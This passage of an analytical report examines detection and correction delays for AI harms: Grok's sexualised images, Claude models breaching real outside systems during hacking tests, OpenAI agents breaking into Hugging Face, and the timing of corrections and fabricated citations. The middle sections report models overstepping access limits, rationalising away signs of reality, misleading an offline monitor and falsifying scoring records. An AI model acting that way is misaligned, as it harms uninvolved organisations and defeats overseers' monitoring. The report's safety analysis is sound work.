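The New York Times used a different method and got a lower figure. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, and another to judge whether a picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by eye. At least 41% met both conditions, which came to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January. In the nine days before that, Grok had posted 311,762 images in total.

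The two estimates are compatible because the newspaper counted only women, while the CCDH also counted men and children. The CCDH also used a broad definition that covers anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also found that revealing images were common, with people in minimal attire in 53% of the more than 20,000 images it analysed. According to Computer Weekly, its data cover 25 December to 1 January, a period that begins before the launch.

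None of these studies tested consent. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with figures that Grok invented from a description. The total is therefore not a count of people undressed against their will. Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring consent because they read the requests. In 1,469 of their 1,526 cases, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone other than themselves, which makes consent unlikely but does not rule it out.

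Their work also gives a reason for caution about classification by AI. Their model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed only 58% of them. They were asking a harder question than the CCDH, whether a user had requested and received an intimate image of a real person, so the 58% can't simply be applied to the CCDH's three million. But the error in the CCDH's total is probably still much larger than the 30,000 from sampling.

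### What each day of delay added

The 3,002,712 sexualised images over 11 days average about 273,000 a day, including about 2,100 that appeared to show children. This average is a poor guide to how many xAI would have prevented by acting a day sooner, because use varied so much from day to day. The CCDH's figure for all images, sexualised or not, is about 4.6 million over the 11 days, and the newspaper's figure for the last nine of those days is 4.4 million. That leaves about 100,000 images a day for 29 and 30 December, compared with nearly 490,000 a day afterwards.

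Use had probably fallen again by the second week. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours early that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 161,000 for the day, about 40% below the average, although Oh may have used a narrower definition.

Suppose, for illustration, that Grok produced 70,000 of the three million images on each of the first two days, 250,000 on 31 December, 500,000 on 1 January and 600,000 on 2 January, then 450,000, 330,000, 250,000, 200,000, 150,000 and 130,000 over the next six days. The table compares how many images an earlier stop would have prevented on this pattern and at a constant rate.

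| Feature stopped at the end of | Prevented, constant rate | Prevented, early peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 2.45 million | 2.86 million |
| 1 January | 1.91 million | 2.11 million |
| 3 January | 1.36 million | 1.06 million |
| 6 January | 0.55 million | 0.28 million |

Because the harm peaked early, the average understates the value of a stop in the first days and overstates the value of one in the last. The opposite was true in the earlier doubling example, where most of the harm fell in the final hours. Here the craze was fading before X restricted anything. When a feature's owner is promoting it to an entire social network, the developer therefore needs someone with the authority to switch it off during launch week, because a review at the end of the month would come after most of the pictures had been made.

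Users made fewer new images late in the surge, but someone whose photograph they altered on 8 January was harmed no less than someone whose photograph they altered on 2 January.

### Why removal did not restore the earlier state

X deleted some of the pictures, but Gilmour reports that on 15 January, the day after the wider restriction, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public in posts on X. One of the 29 began as a selfie that a child had taken before school. If the sample is representative, about 6,700 images of children from the 11 days were still public, with a range of roughly 4,500 to 9,600.

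According to Engadget, the CCDH found that images could still be reached at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. Anyone who had kept an address could still open the image and share it.

X could have repaired that technical fault by deleting the files, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already saved or undo what a classmate or an employer had seen. McGlynn and colleagues (2021), cited by Fontana and colleagues, interviewed 75 people and found that image-based sexual abuse causes isolation and ruptured social lives as well as immediate distress. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, if remedy succeeds only one time in ten, 90% of the harm remains even when detection is certain.

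People who complained about a picture could not count on a quick removal. In an earlier test of X's reporting system, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, X removed no images in three weeks when they were reported as non-consensual sexual images, but it removed images quickly after copyright complaints.

In June 2026, five months after the wider restriction, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on Grok's platform.

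### xAI's position and the regulators' cases

In a January 2026 statement, X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It said it removes such material, acts against the accounts responsible and reports to the police people who seek images of child abuse. Musk placed the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (*Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, The Star, 2026). Punishing users may deter some of them, but it happens after the picture is public.

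Musk also said he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok. That denial does not cover the whole complaint, because the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image does not require nudity.

The quickest official action was to block the chatbot. Indonesia did so on 10 January, twelve days after the launch, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI promised or introduced safeguards.

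Formal proceedings have moved much more slowly. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. Nine months later, it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Meanwhile, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said explicitly that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

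The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which began in January, was also undecided on 3 December. In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law. In the United States, the plaintiffs against xAI include the city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee, who say that a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images.

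A regulator's decision that takes most of a year comes too late to shorten a surge that lasts days, although the threat of a decision may shorten it. X announced its wider restriction two days after Ofcom opened its case, but several governments were also pressing X by then, so the timing alone doesn't show whose pressure, if any, led to the restriction.

X's restrictions did not cover Grok's website and app, and British law has a similar gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

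## Claude's intrusions into real systems in 2026: found months later by searching old records

Grok's altered pictures were public as soon as Grok posted them. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems four times, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for weeks or months. The company had kept transcripts of what the models did, but nobody had read the ones that recorded the break-ins.

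The intrusions happened while Anthropic was testing how well its models could hack. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text, in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models attacked real systems. This harmed organisations that had no part in the test. How long an intrusion goes undetected and whether the damage can be repaired matter as much to them as they would if a customer had been using the model.

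### Onset and discovery

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents the company found. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which had happened before the others.

| Model | Effect on outside parties | Onset | Discovery | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | January | August | 182 to 242 days |
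| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Copied a company's user data and deleted an account | April or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security firm's database | April or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | June | 24 July | 24 to 53 days |

The delays are ranges because Anthropic gives months rather than exact dates. The earliest of the three incidents found in July happened in April, so it went undetected for at least 85 days. The June date comes from the research model's reasoning during its run.

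Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and ended without anyone at Anthropic stepping in. One session ran out of time, for example, and the research model stopped after recognising the name of a real company. The months of delay still added to the harm because the route to the internet stayed open after the January run, and the research model used the same route in June. If somebody had read the January transcript that month, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the route, and a check of Irregular's other test environments might have prevented the remaining two incidents.

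Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a similar test. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had found three incidents by the next day, so almost all of the delay came before anyone started looking.

### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed some evaluations, especially those run with outside firms. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

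Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The July review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them belonged to the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample a 6% chance. Even if the sample had included one, a reviewer would still have had to recognise the attack. Reading every run by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken one person about 12 working years.

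The AI agents Anthropic used for the July search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set, which included the January incident, in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Actions by outsiders therefore led to both discoveries.

The January model had accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the exercise impossible to solve. It tried eight times to end the test, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. An alert on the first failed attempt could have led someone to read the transcript before the model attacked anyone.

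After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

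### A package removed within an hour

An automatic check caught part of one incident much sooner. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that test new packages in isolation. One of the 15 leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

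At 15 systems an hour, a package that stayed up for 30 days would reach 10,800 systems. The total would probably have been far lower, because scanners seldom need to install the same package repeatedly and ordinary programmers had no reason to look for this one. A package that people were likely to install by mistake could have done much more damage in the same hour.

PyPI removed the package but could not stop the model that made it. Only Anthropic or Irregular could end the run, and neither knew about it. Mythos 5 was preparing another package when its session ran out of time. Detecting the package took under an hour, while detecting the model's role took weeks or months. Reporting only the first figure would make the monitoring look much better than it was.

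### What the affected organisations could repair

Anthropic notified the three organisations in the first group on 27 July. By the time it published its account three days later, it had reached two of them, and Anthropic reports that neither had noticed anything. Those two therefore had no reason to start repairs until Anthropic reached them.

| Effect | Possible repair | What a long delay changes |
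|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and access keys | The owner replaces them | Anyone who holds them can go on using them |
| Settings that the January model changed to make a system easier to enter | The owner changes them back | Other attackers may get in |
| A deleted user account | The owner restores it from a backup | The backup may have expired |
| Copied email addresses, chat histories and other personal data | Whoever holds the copies deletes them | The people concerned get no warning, and more copies may exist |

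Earlier detection would have helped most with the passwords and settings. Suppose replacing a stolen password in time prevents further harm 95% of the time, while an attempt to recover copied data succeeds 10% of the time. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, raising the chance of timely detection from 10% to 90% cuts the unrecovered share of the harm from 90.5% to 14.5% for the password, but only from 99% to 91% for the data.

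The 10% may be too pessimistic here. A criminal who steals personal data may sell it, whereas many of the copies in these incidents probably ended up in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic can delete those once investigators no longer need them, but a model, and perhaps some of the people investigating it, will still have read private chats.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of the model's actions.

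| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking by customers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| "Auto mode", which checks each action before the model takes it | 55% denied | 66% denied | 7% denied |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 50% flagged | About 1% flagged | Incident flagged |
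| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Not reported | About 50% flagged | Nothing flagged |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because those classifiers react to the exercise's instructions, which ask for hacking. They would have stopped the legitimate test too, so Anthropic leaves them off in such tests.

The offline monitor is the more useful case, because a developer can run it without interrupting the test. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor therefore classified its actions as harming nobody. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. The same change made detection worse for the research model's incident, which the monitor had caught only because the model wrote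 that it had done harm. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of incident should run the monitor on each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning.

The large search of old transcripts may have the same weakness, since Claude read those transcripts too. The search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, but another model's confident explanation could have misled Claude.

Anthropic has since built monitors that block the action, end the task and alert a person when a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic designed them after learning what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker than it would be for one built before the incidents.

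A monitor's speed matters as well as its accuracy. An offline monitor that read each transcript the next morning would have cut the delay from months to about a day. That would have been soon enough for the owners to replace most of the stolen passwords, but too late for the 15 systems that ran the package. Protecting those systems required a monitor that could stop the upload.

### Anthropic's revised account of the cause

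In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. It had told the models that they were offline, so their mistake about their surroundings was arguably reasonable. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It now described their reasoning as biased, because they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and their behaviour as reckless. Three experiments support the change:

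- **Judging the evidence separately.** Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions.
- **Adding stronger evidence.** Researchers replayed the run from two earlier points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to say that it might be real but continued about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan for the upload only when they inserted a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet.
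- **Repeating the decision to stop.** Researchers replayed the research model's run from the point at which it had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic conceded that the models' stated beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what they actually believed. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

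Closing the open connection would be enough if it were the whole problem, but if the model is also reckless, it may do similar harm wherever a safeguard fails. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulation pushed the models towards misbehaviour, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

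Anthropic published this diagnosis 47 days after it found the first three incidents. It completed detection on 24 July but did not yet know enough to choose the right fix for the model.

Claude's release tests also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has added one, which should help with this kind of failure but provides little information about other kinds.

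Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter METR review based solely on the company's internal risk report from August, so it cannot replace an examination of the transcripts.

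### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search also began in hacking tests. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
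|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a shared message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the tests. They advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and begins repairs |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy private data |
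| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

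OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise its part in it. By then Hugging Face had found the attack, stopped it and told the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an automated system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security data. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew the source. He also notes that no law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, so Anthropic's search followed from a voluntary announcement.

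OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. When it tried them afterwards, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. An alert would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion, since on 27 June staff had received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed the rule for the most severe alerts, so that responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

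Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, while the organisations Claude broke into did not notice theirs. This may be partly because the Hugging Face attack was so large. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. Each Claude run involved a single copy of the model. Hugging Face also had staff and software watching for intrusions, which a smaller company may not have. A developer that waits for victims to complain will therefore tend to hear about large attacks on well-defended organisations and miss small ones.

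Searching old transcripts can reveal those smaller attacks if the transcripts are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification by OpenAI's agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsification was aimed at the test's automatic scoring, but false entries can also mislead human investigators. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

Early detection let Hugging Face repair some of the damage before it knew who had caused it. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The copying of data is harder to undo. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and placed some private data in public datasets on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face can take those datasets down, but anyone who already downloaded them may still have a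 copy.

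## What a late correction can still do: research on how information spreads

After a developer stops a faulty model, people can keep repeating what it told them. The formulas for reach given earlier leave out this repetition because they cover only the period before containment. Economists and social scientists have studied how people copy fashions, rumours and social media posts, and their work helps to estimate how much harm a late correction can still prevent.

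### How copying becomes rational

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that people can copy one another into a mistake even when they care only about choosing correctly. In an information cascade, each person follows earlier choices and disregards their own evidence.

Suppose the farmers in a village decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has tried it on a small plot, and such a trial is right 70% of the time. Farmers can see what their neighbours chose but not how the neighbours' trials went.

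Ana decides first and has only her own trial to go on, so she follows its result. Ben can work out Ana's result from her choice. If his own result matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it differs, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Copying starts with Carla. Suppose Ana and Ben both planted the new seed, but Carla's trial went badly. Ana must have had a good result. Ben probably did too, although he may have had a bad one and planted after a coin toss. Carla weighs this against her own result and finds a 57% chance that the seed is better, so she plants it. Dev, who decides next, knows that Carla would have planted whatever her trial showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was and also copies, as does everyone after him.

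If Ana and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carla has to rely on her own trial, as Ana did. For trials with accuracy p, the chances after two farmers have chosen are as follows.

| After two farmers | Formula | With p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else copies the right choice | p(1 + p)/2 | 59.5% |
| Everyone else copies the wrong choice | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 19.5% |
| Nobody copies yet | p(1 − p) | 21% |

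When nobody copies yet, the next two farmers face the same odds again. The chance that the village eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore 19.5% divided by 79%, or 24.7%. The general formula is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

Copying also starts quickly. After ten farmers, the chance that it has not begun is about 1 in 2,400.

A farmer who ignored the neighbours would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps a little. But if 101 farmers shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 villages. In a cascade, nearly all of that evidence goes unused, because nobody can infer it from the farmers' choices.

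### Changing a belief without undoing its effects

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can end it. Suppose a thousand farmers have planted the new seed when the local agricultural office publishes a trial finding that it is worse. The office's trials are right only 65% of the time. The next farmer knows that everyone after Ben was copying, so the report has to outweigh only Ana's and Ben's choices. If this farmer's own trial also went badly, the report lowers the chance that the new seed is better from 57% to 41%, and the farmer keeps planting the old seed.

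Repeated public evidence helps even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a group of 1,000 people with signals that are 75% accurate settles on the right choice. With no public information, the rate is 81%. One public signal, on average, raises it to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

These figures describe what later people choose. Each person in the model chooses once, so a correction that comes after the thousandth farmer has chosen can't help the first thousand. How much that matters depends on whether their choice can be reversed. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because people disliked the taste. The growers could go back to their old seed the next spring. Another of their examples is the removal of tonsils without a good medical reason.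 New evidence may persuade surgeons to stop, but it can't undo the operations they have already performed.

The model probably makes beliefs look easier to change than they are, because its farmers know exactly when copying began. Real people may treat a thousand planted fields as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. The model does support publishing an early warning once copying is under way. Choices made after copying begins reveal nothing new, so even weak public evidence helps everyone who has yet to choose. A weak warning published before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first choices less informative.

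### How fast false posts spread

Research on social media measures how far posts spread, which is easier to observe than why people share them. Someone may repost a false story because they believe it, because others have shared it or because they want to mock it. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about information cascades.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories reached more people than true ones and passed through longer chains of sharing. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), which Ugander also worked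 on, reports that the differences in the shape of these chains disappeared when Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories of equal reach.

False stories still reached more people, but they seem to have spread in much the same way as popular true ones. A platform therefore probably can't identify a false story from its sharing pattern alone. Someone has to check the story's claims, and it keeps spreading while they do.

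Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, applied a model inspired by research on infectious disease to 10.5 million tweets about the 2020 US election. They found that common remedies for misinformation were unlikely to work well alone, but that combining them could reduce its spread substantially.

Even complete removal has to be fast to prevent most reposts. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that about half of a post's reposts came in its first 5 hours and 80% within 16 hours. At that rate, removing a post after 5 hours prevents at most about half of its reposts, and removing it after 16 hours prevents at most a fifth.

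### How soon a correction must appear

X's Community Notes provide the best evidence on corrections that leave the original post up. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each post that received a visible note with a similar one that did not, and compared how reposting changed in each pair. Notes cut later reposts by 62.0%, but they cut total reposts over a post's first 36 hours by an average of only 15.3%.

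The notes had little effect on total reposts because they came so late. The average post with a note received half of its 36-hour reposts within 6.25 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. A note's overall effect is roughly its effect on later reposts multiplied by the share of reposts still to come. If 20% remain and the note prevents 62% of those, it prevents about 12% overall.

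Slaughter and colleagues reached similar results with a different method. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received visible notes. They compared each of these with a weighted average of posts without visible notes whose earlier growth had been almost the same. Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% and total reposts by 11.6%. The table shows how the reductions varied with the delay.

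| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A note that appeared on the second day still discouraged many of the people who saw it from reposting, but few people were still reposting by then. The rows compare different posts, so some of the variation may have causes other than speed. Chuai and colleagues also estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, the notes would have prevented 53.1% of all reposts. If every note had appeared after 24 hours, they would have had no statistically detectable effect on the total.

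Reposts may also overstate how much notes help. Notes reduced later views by only 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, and a false claim can mislead someone who reads it without sharing it. When a note appeared on a post more than 47 hours old, views grew 13.6% faster than they otherwise would have. A very late correction may draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading.

Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note roughly doubled the odds that a post's author would delete it. This effect doesn't depend on how many reposts are still to come. Deletion stops the post itself from spreading further, although screenshots and earlier readers' beliefs remain.

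*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), however, cites another analysis by Chuai's group that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. This could happen if notes influence later readers but arrive after most of the engagement. I find the reduction in later reposts convincing because two groups found it with different methods, but the reduction in total spread is small enough for a study to miss.

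These averages also cover only posts that received a visible note, and most never do. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that 87.9% never gathered enough votes for a verdict. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for the verdict. The first wait roughly corresponds to this report's detection latency, and the second to its response latency. Even if volunteers had spotted every misleading post immediately, the typical correction would still have taken about seven hours and missed the post's busiest period.

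### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems, which they built as members of the Community Notes team. In June 2026, the system wrote 52% of the notes X showed. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the system's note came first 60% of the time. The number of notes X shows each day has risen by 86% since AI systems began writing them.

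Timing seems to be a bigger obstacle for AI notes than quality. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Volunteers across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more highly. But on posts with both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came first, because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it.

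X has since given its more successful AI writers earlier access to posts, but the median post was still about three hours old when it entered the fastest feed that Miller and colleagues describe. A note then needs about ten human ratings before X can show it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. Writing notes faster doesn't shorten the wait for those ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) therefore proposes changing the rule that selects notes, so that good ones are more likely to appear.

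Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker measured whether AI notes reduce the spread of false posts. More notes and earlier notes should help, but how much is unknown.

### From public posts to private answers

The repost studies apply fairly directly to Grok's altered pictures, which appeared on X itself. They apply less well to a chatbot's answers, many of which only one person ever reads. Nobody else can flag those answers, so an error in one may take much longer to detect than a false post.

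A faulty model can also mislead many people without their copying one another. Suppose 10,000 people separately ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, and it gives them all the same wrong answer. If some of them later compare notes, their agreement will look like strong evidence, although all their answers came from one source. As in a cascade, the number of people who agree is a poor guide to whether they are right. Asking the same model again would not provide an independent check either.

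A late correction helps much more with a steady fault of this kind than with a viral post. After 16 hours, only about 20% of a typical post's reposts are still to come. If a model would otherwise repeat an error at a constant rate for 30 days, 98% of the wrong answers are still to come after 16 hours. Even a fix on day 29 would prevent the wrong answers on day 30. The developer can also prevent all the remaining wrong answers by fixing the model, while a note on X persuades only some readers.

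Reaching people who have already received a wrong answer is harder. A Community Note stays attached to the post, where returning readers can see it. A chatbot's developer could add a similar notice to old conversations, but only if it had kept them and could identify the affected answers. Some users would never reopen the conversation, and others would already have taken the medicines.

Many errors fall between these two patterns, because the model gives them to people separately and some of those people then publish them. There is no good public estimate of how often this happens across all uses of AI. References to nonexistent court cases and scientific papers are the easiest of these errors to count, because anyone can look up a reference.

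### Fabricated references in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of decisions in cases involving AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of them involve people who represent themselves.

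The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth-quarter count was 117 with more than five weeks left, so it will rise. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and does not consider invented citations a major problem. The database covers only what courts have dealt with, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

Courts have an advantage in detecting such errors because the opposing side has a reason to check every citation. But nobody appears to have published data on how long after filing the errors are typically found.

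A prompt correction can leave misleading content in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The response took one day if measured by the date of the new filing, but the brief was still misleading.

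An invented case can also outlast the filing that cited it, because a judge who criticises the case may have to name it, and the name then enters the databases that lawyers search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how those databases represent such cases. Unless the entry is clearly labelled, a reader could mistake the fake case for a real one.

### Fabricated references in scientific papers

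Scientific papers have no opposing side with a reason to check each reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each title in several databases and measured how much the share they could not find had risen from its level before ChatGPT. They estimated from this increase that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 fabricated references.

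The fake references are scattered thinly across many papers, and most don't come from a few careless authors. This is what one would expect if models were inventing references for many authors separately and some authors weren't checking. Even specialists in language models let them through. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one fake reference from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025.

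An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, also found a steep rise in fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of biomedical papers that contain at least one.

| Publication date | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
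| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers over just over three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many, 8,140, for a single month of papers in the same biomedical collection. Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Practical Neurology points out that the audit left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main biomedical index. An invented paper will often lack one, so the audit's figure is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total. Zhao and colleagues counted a statistical excess, which may include some real references that are hard to find.

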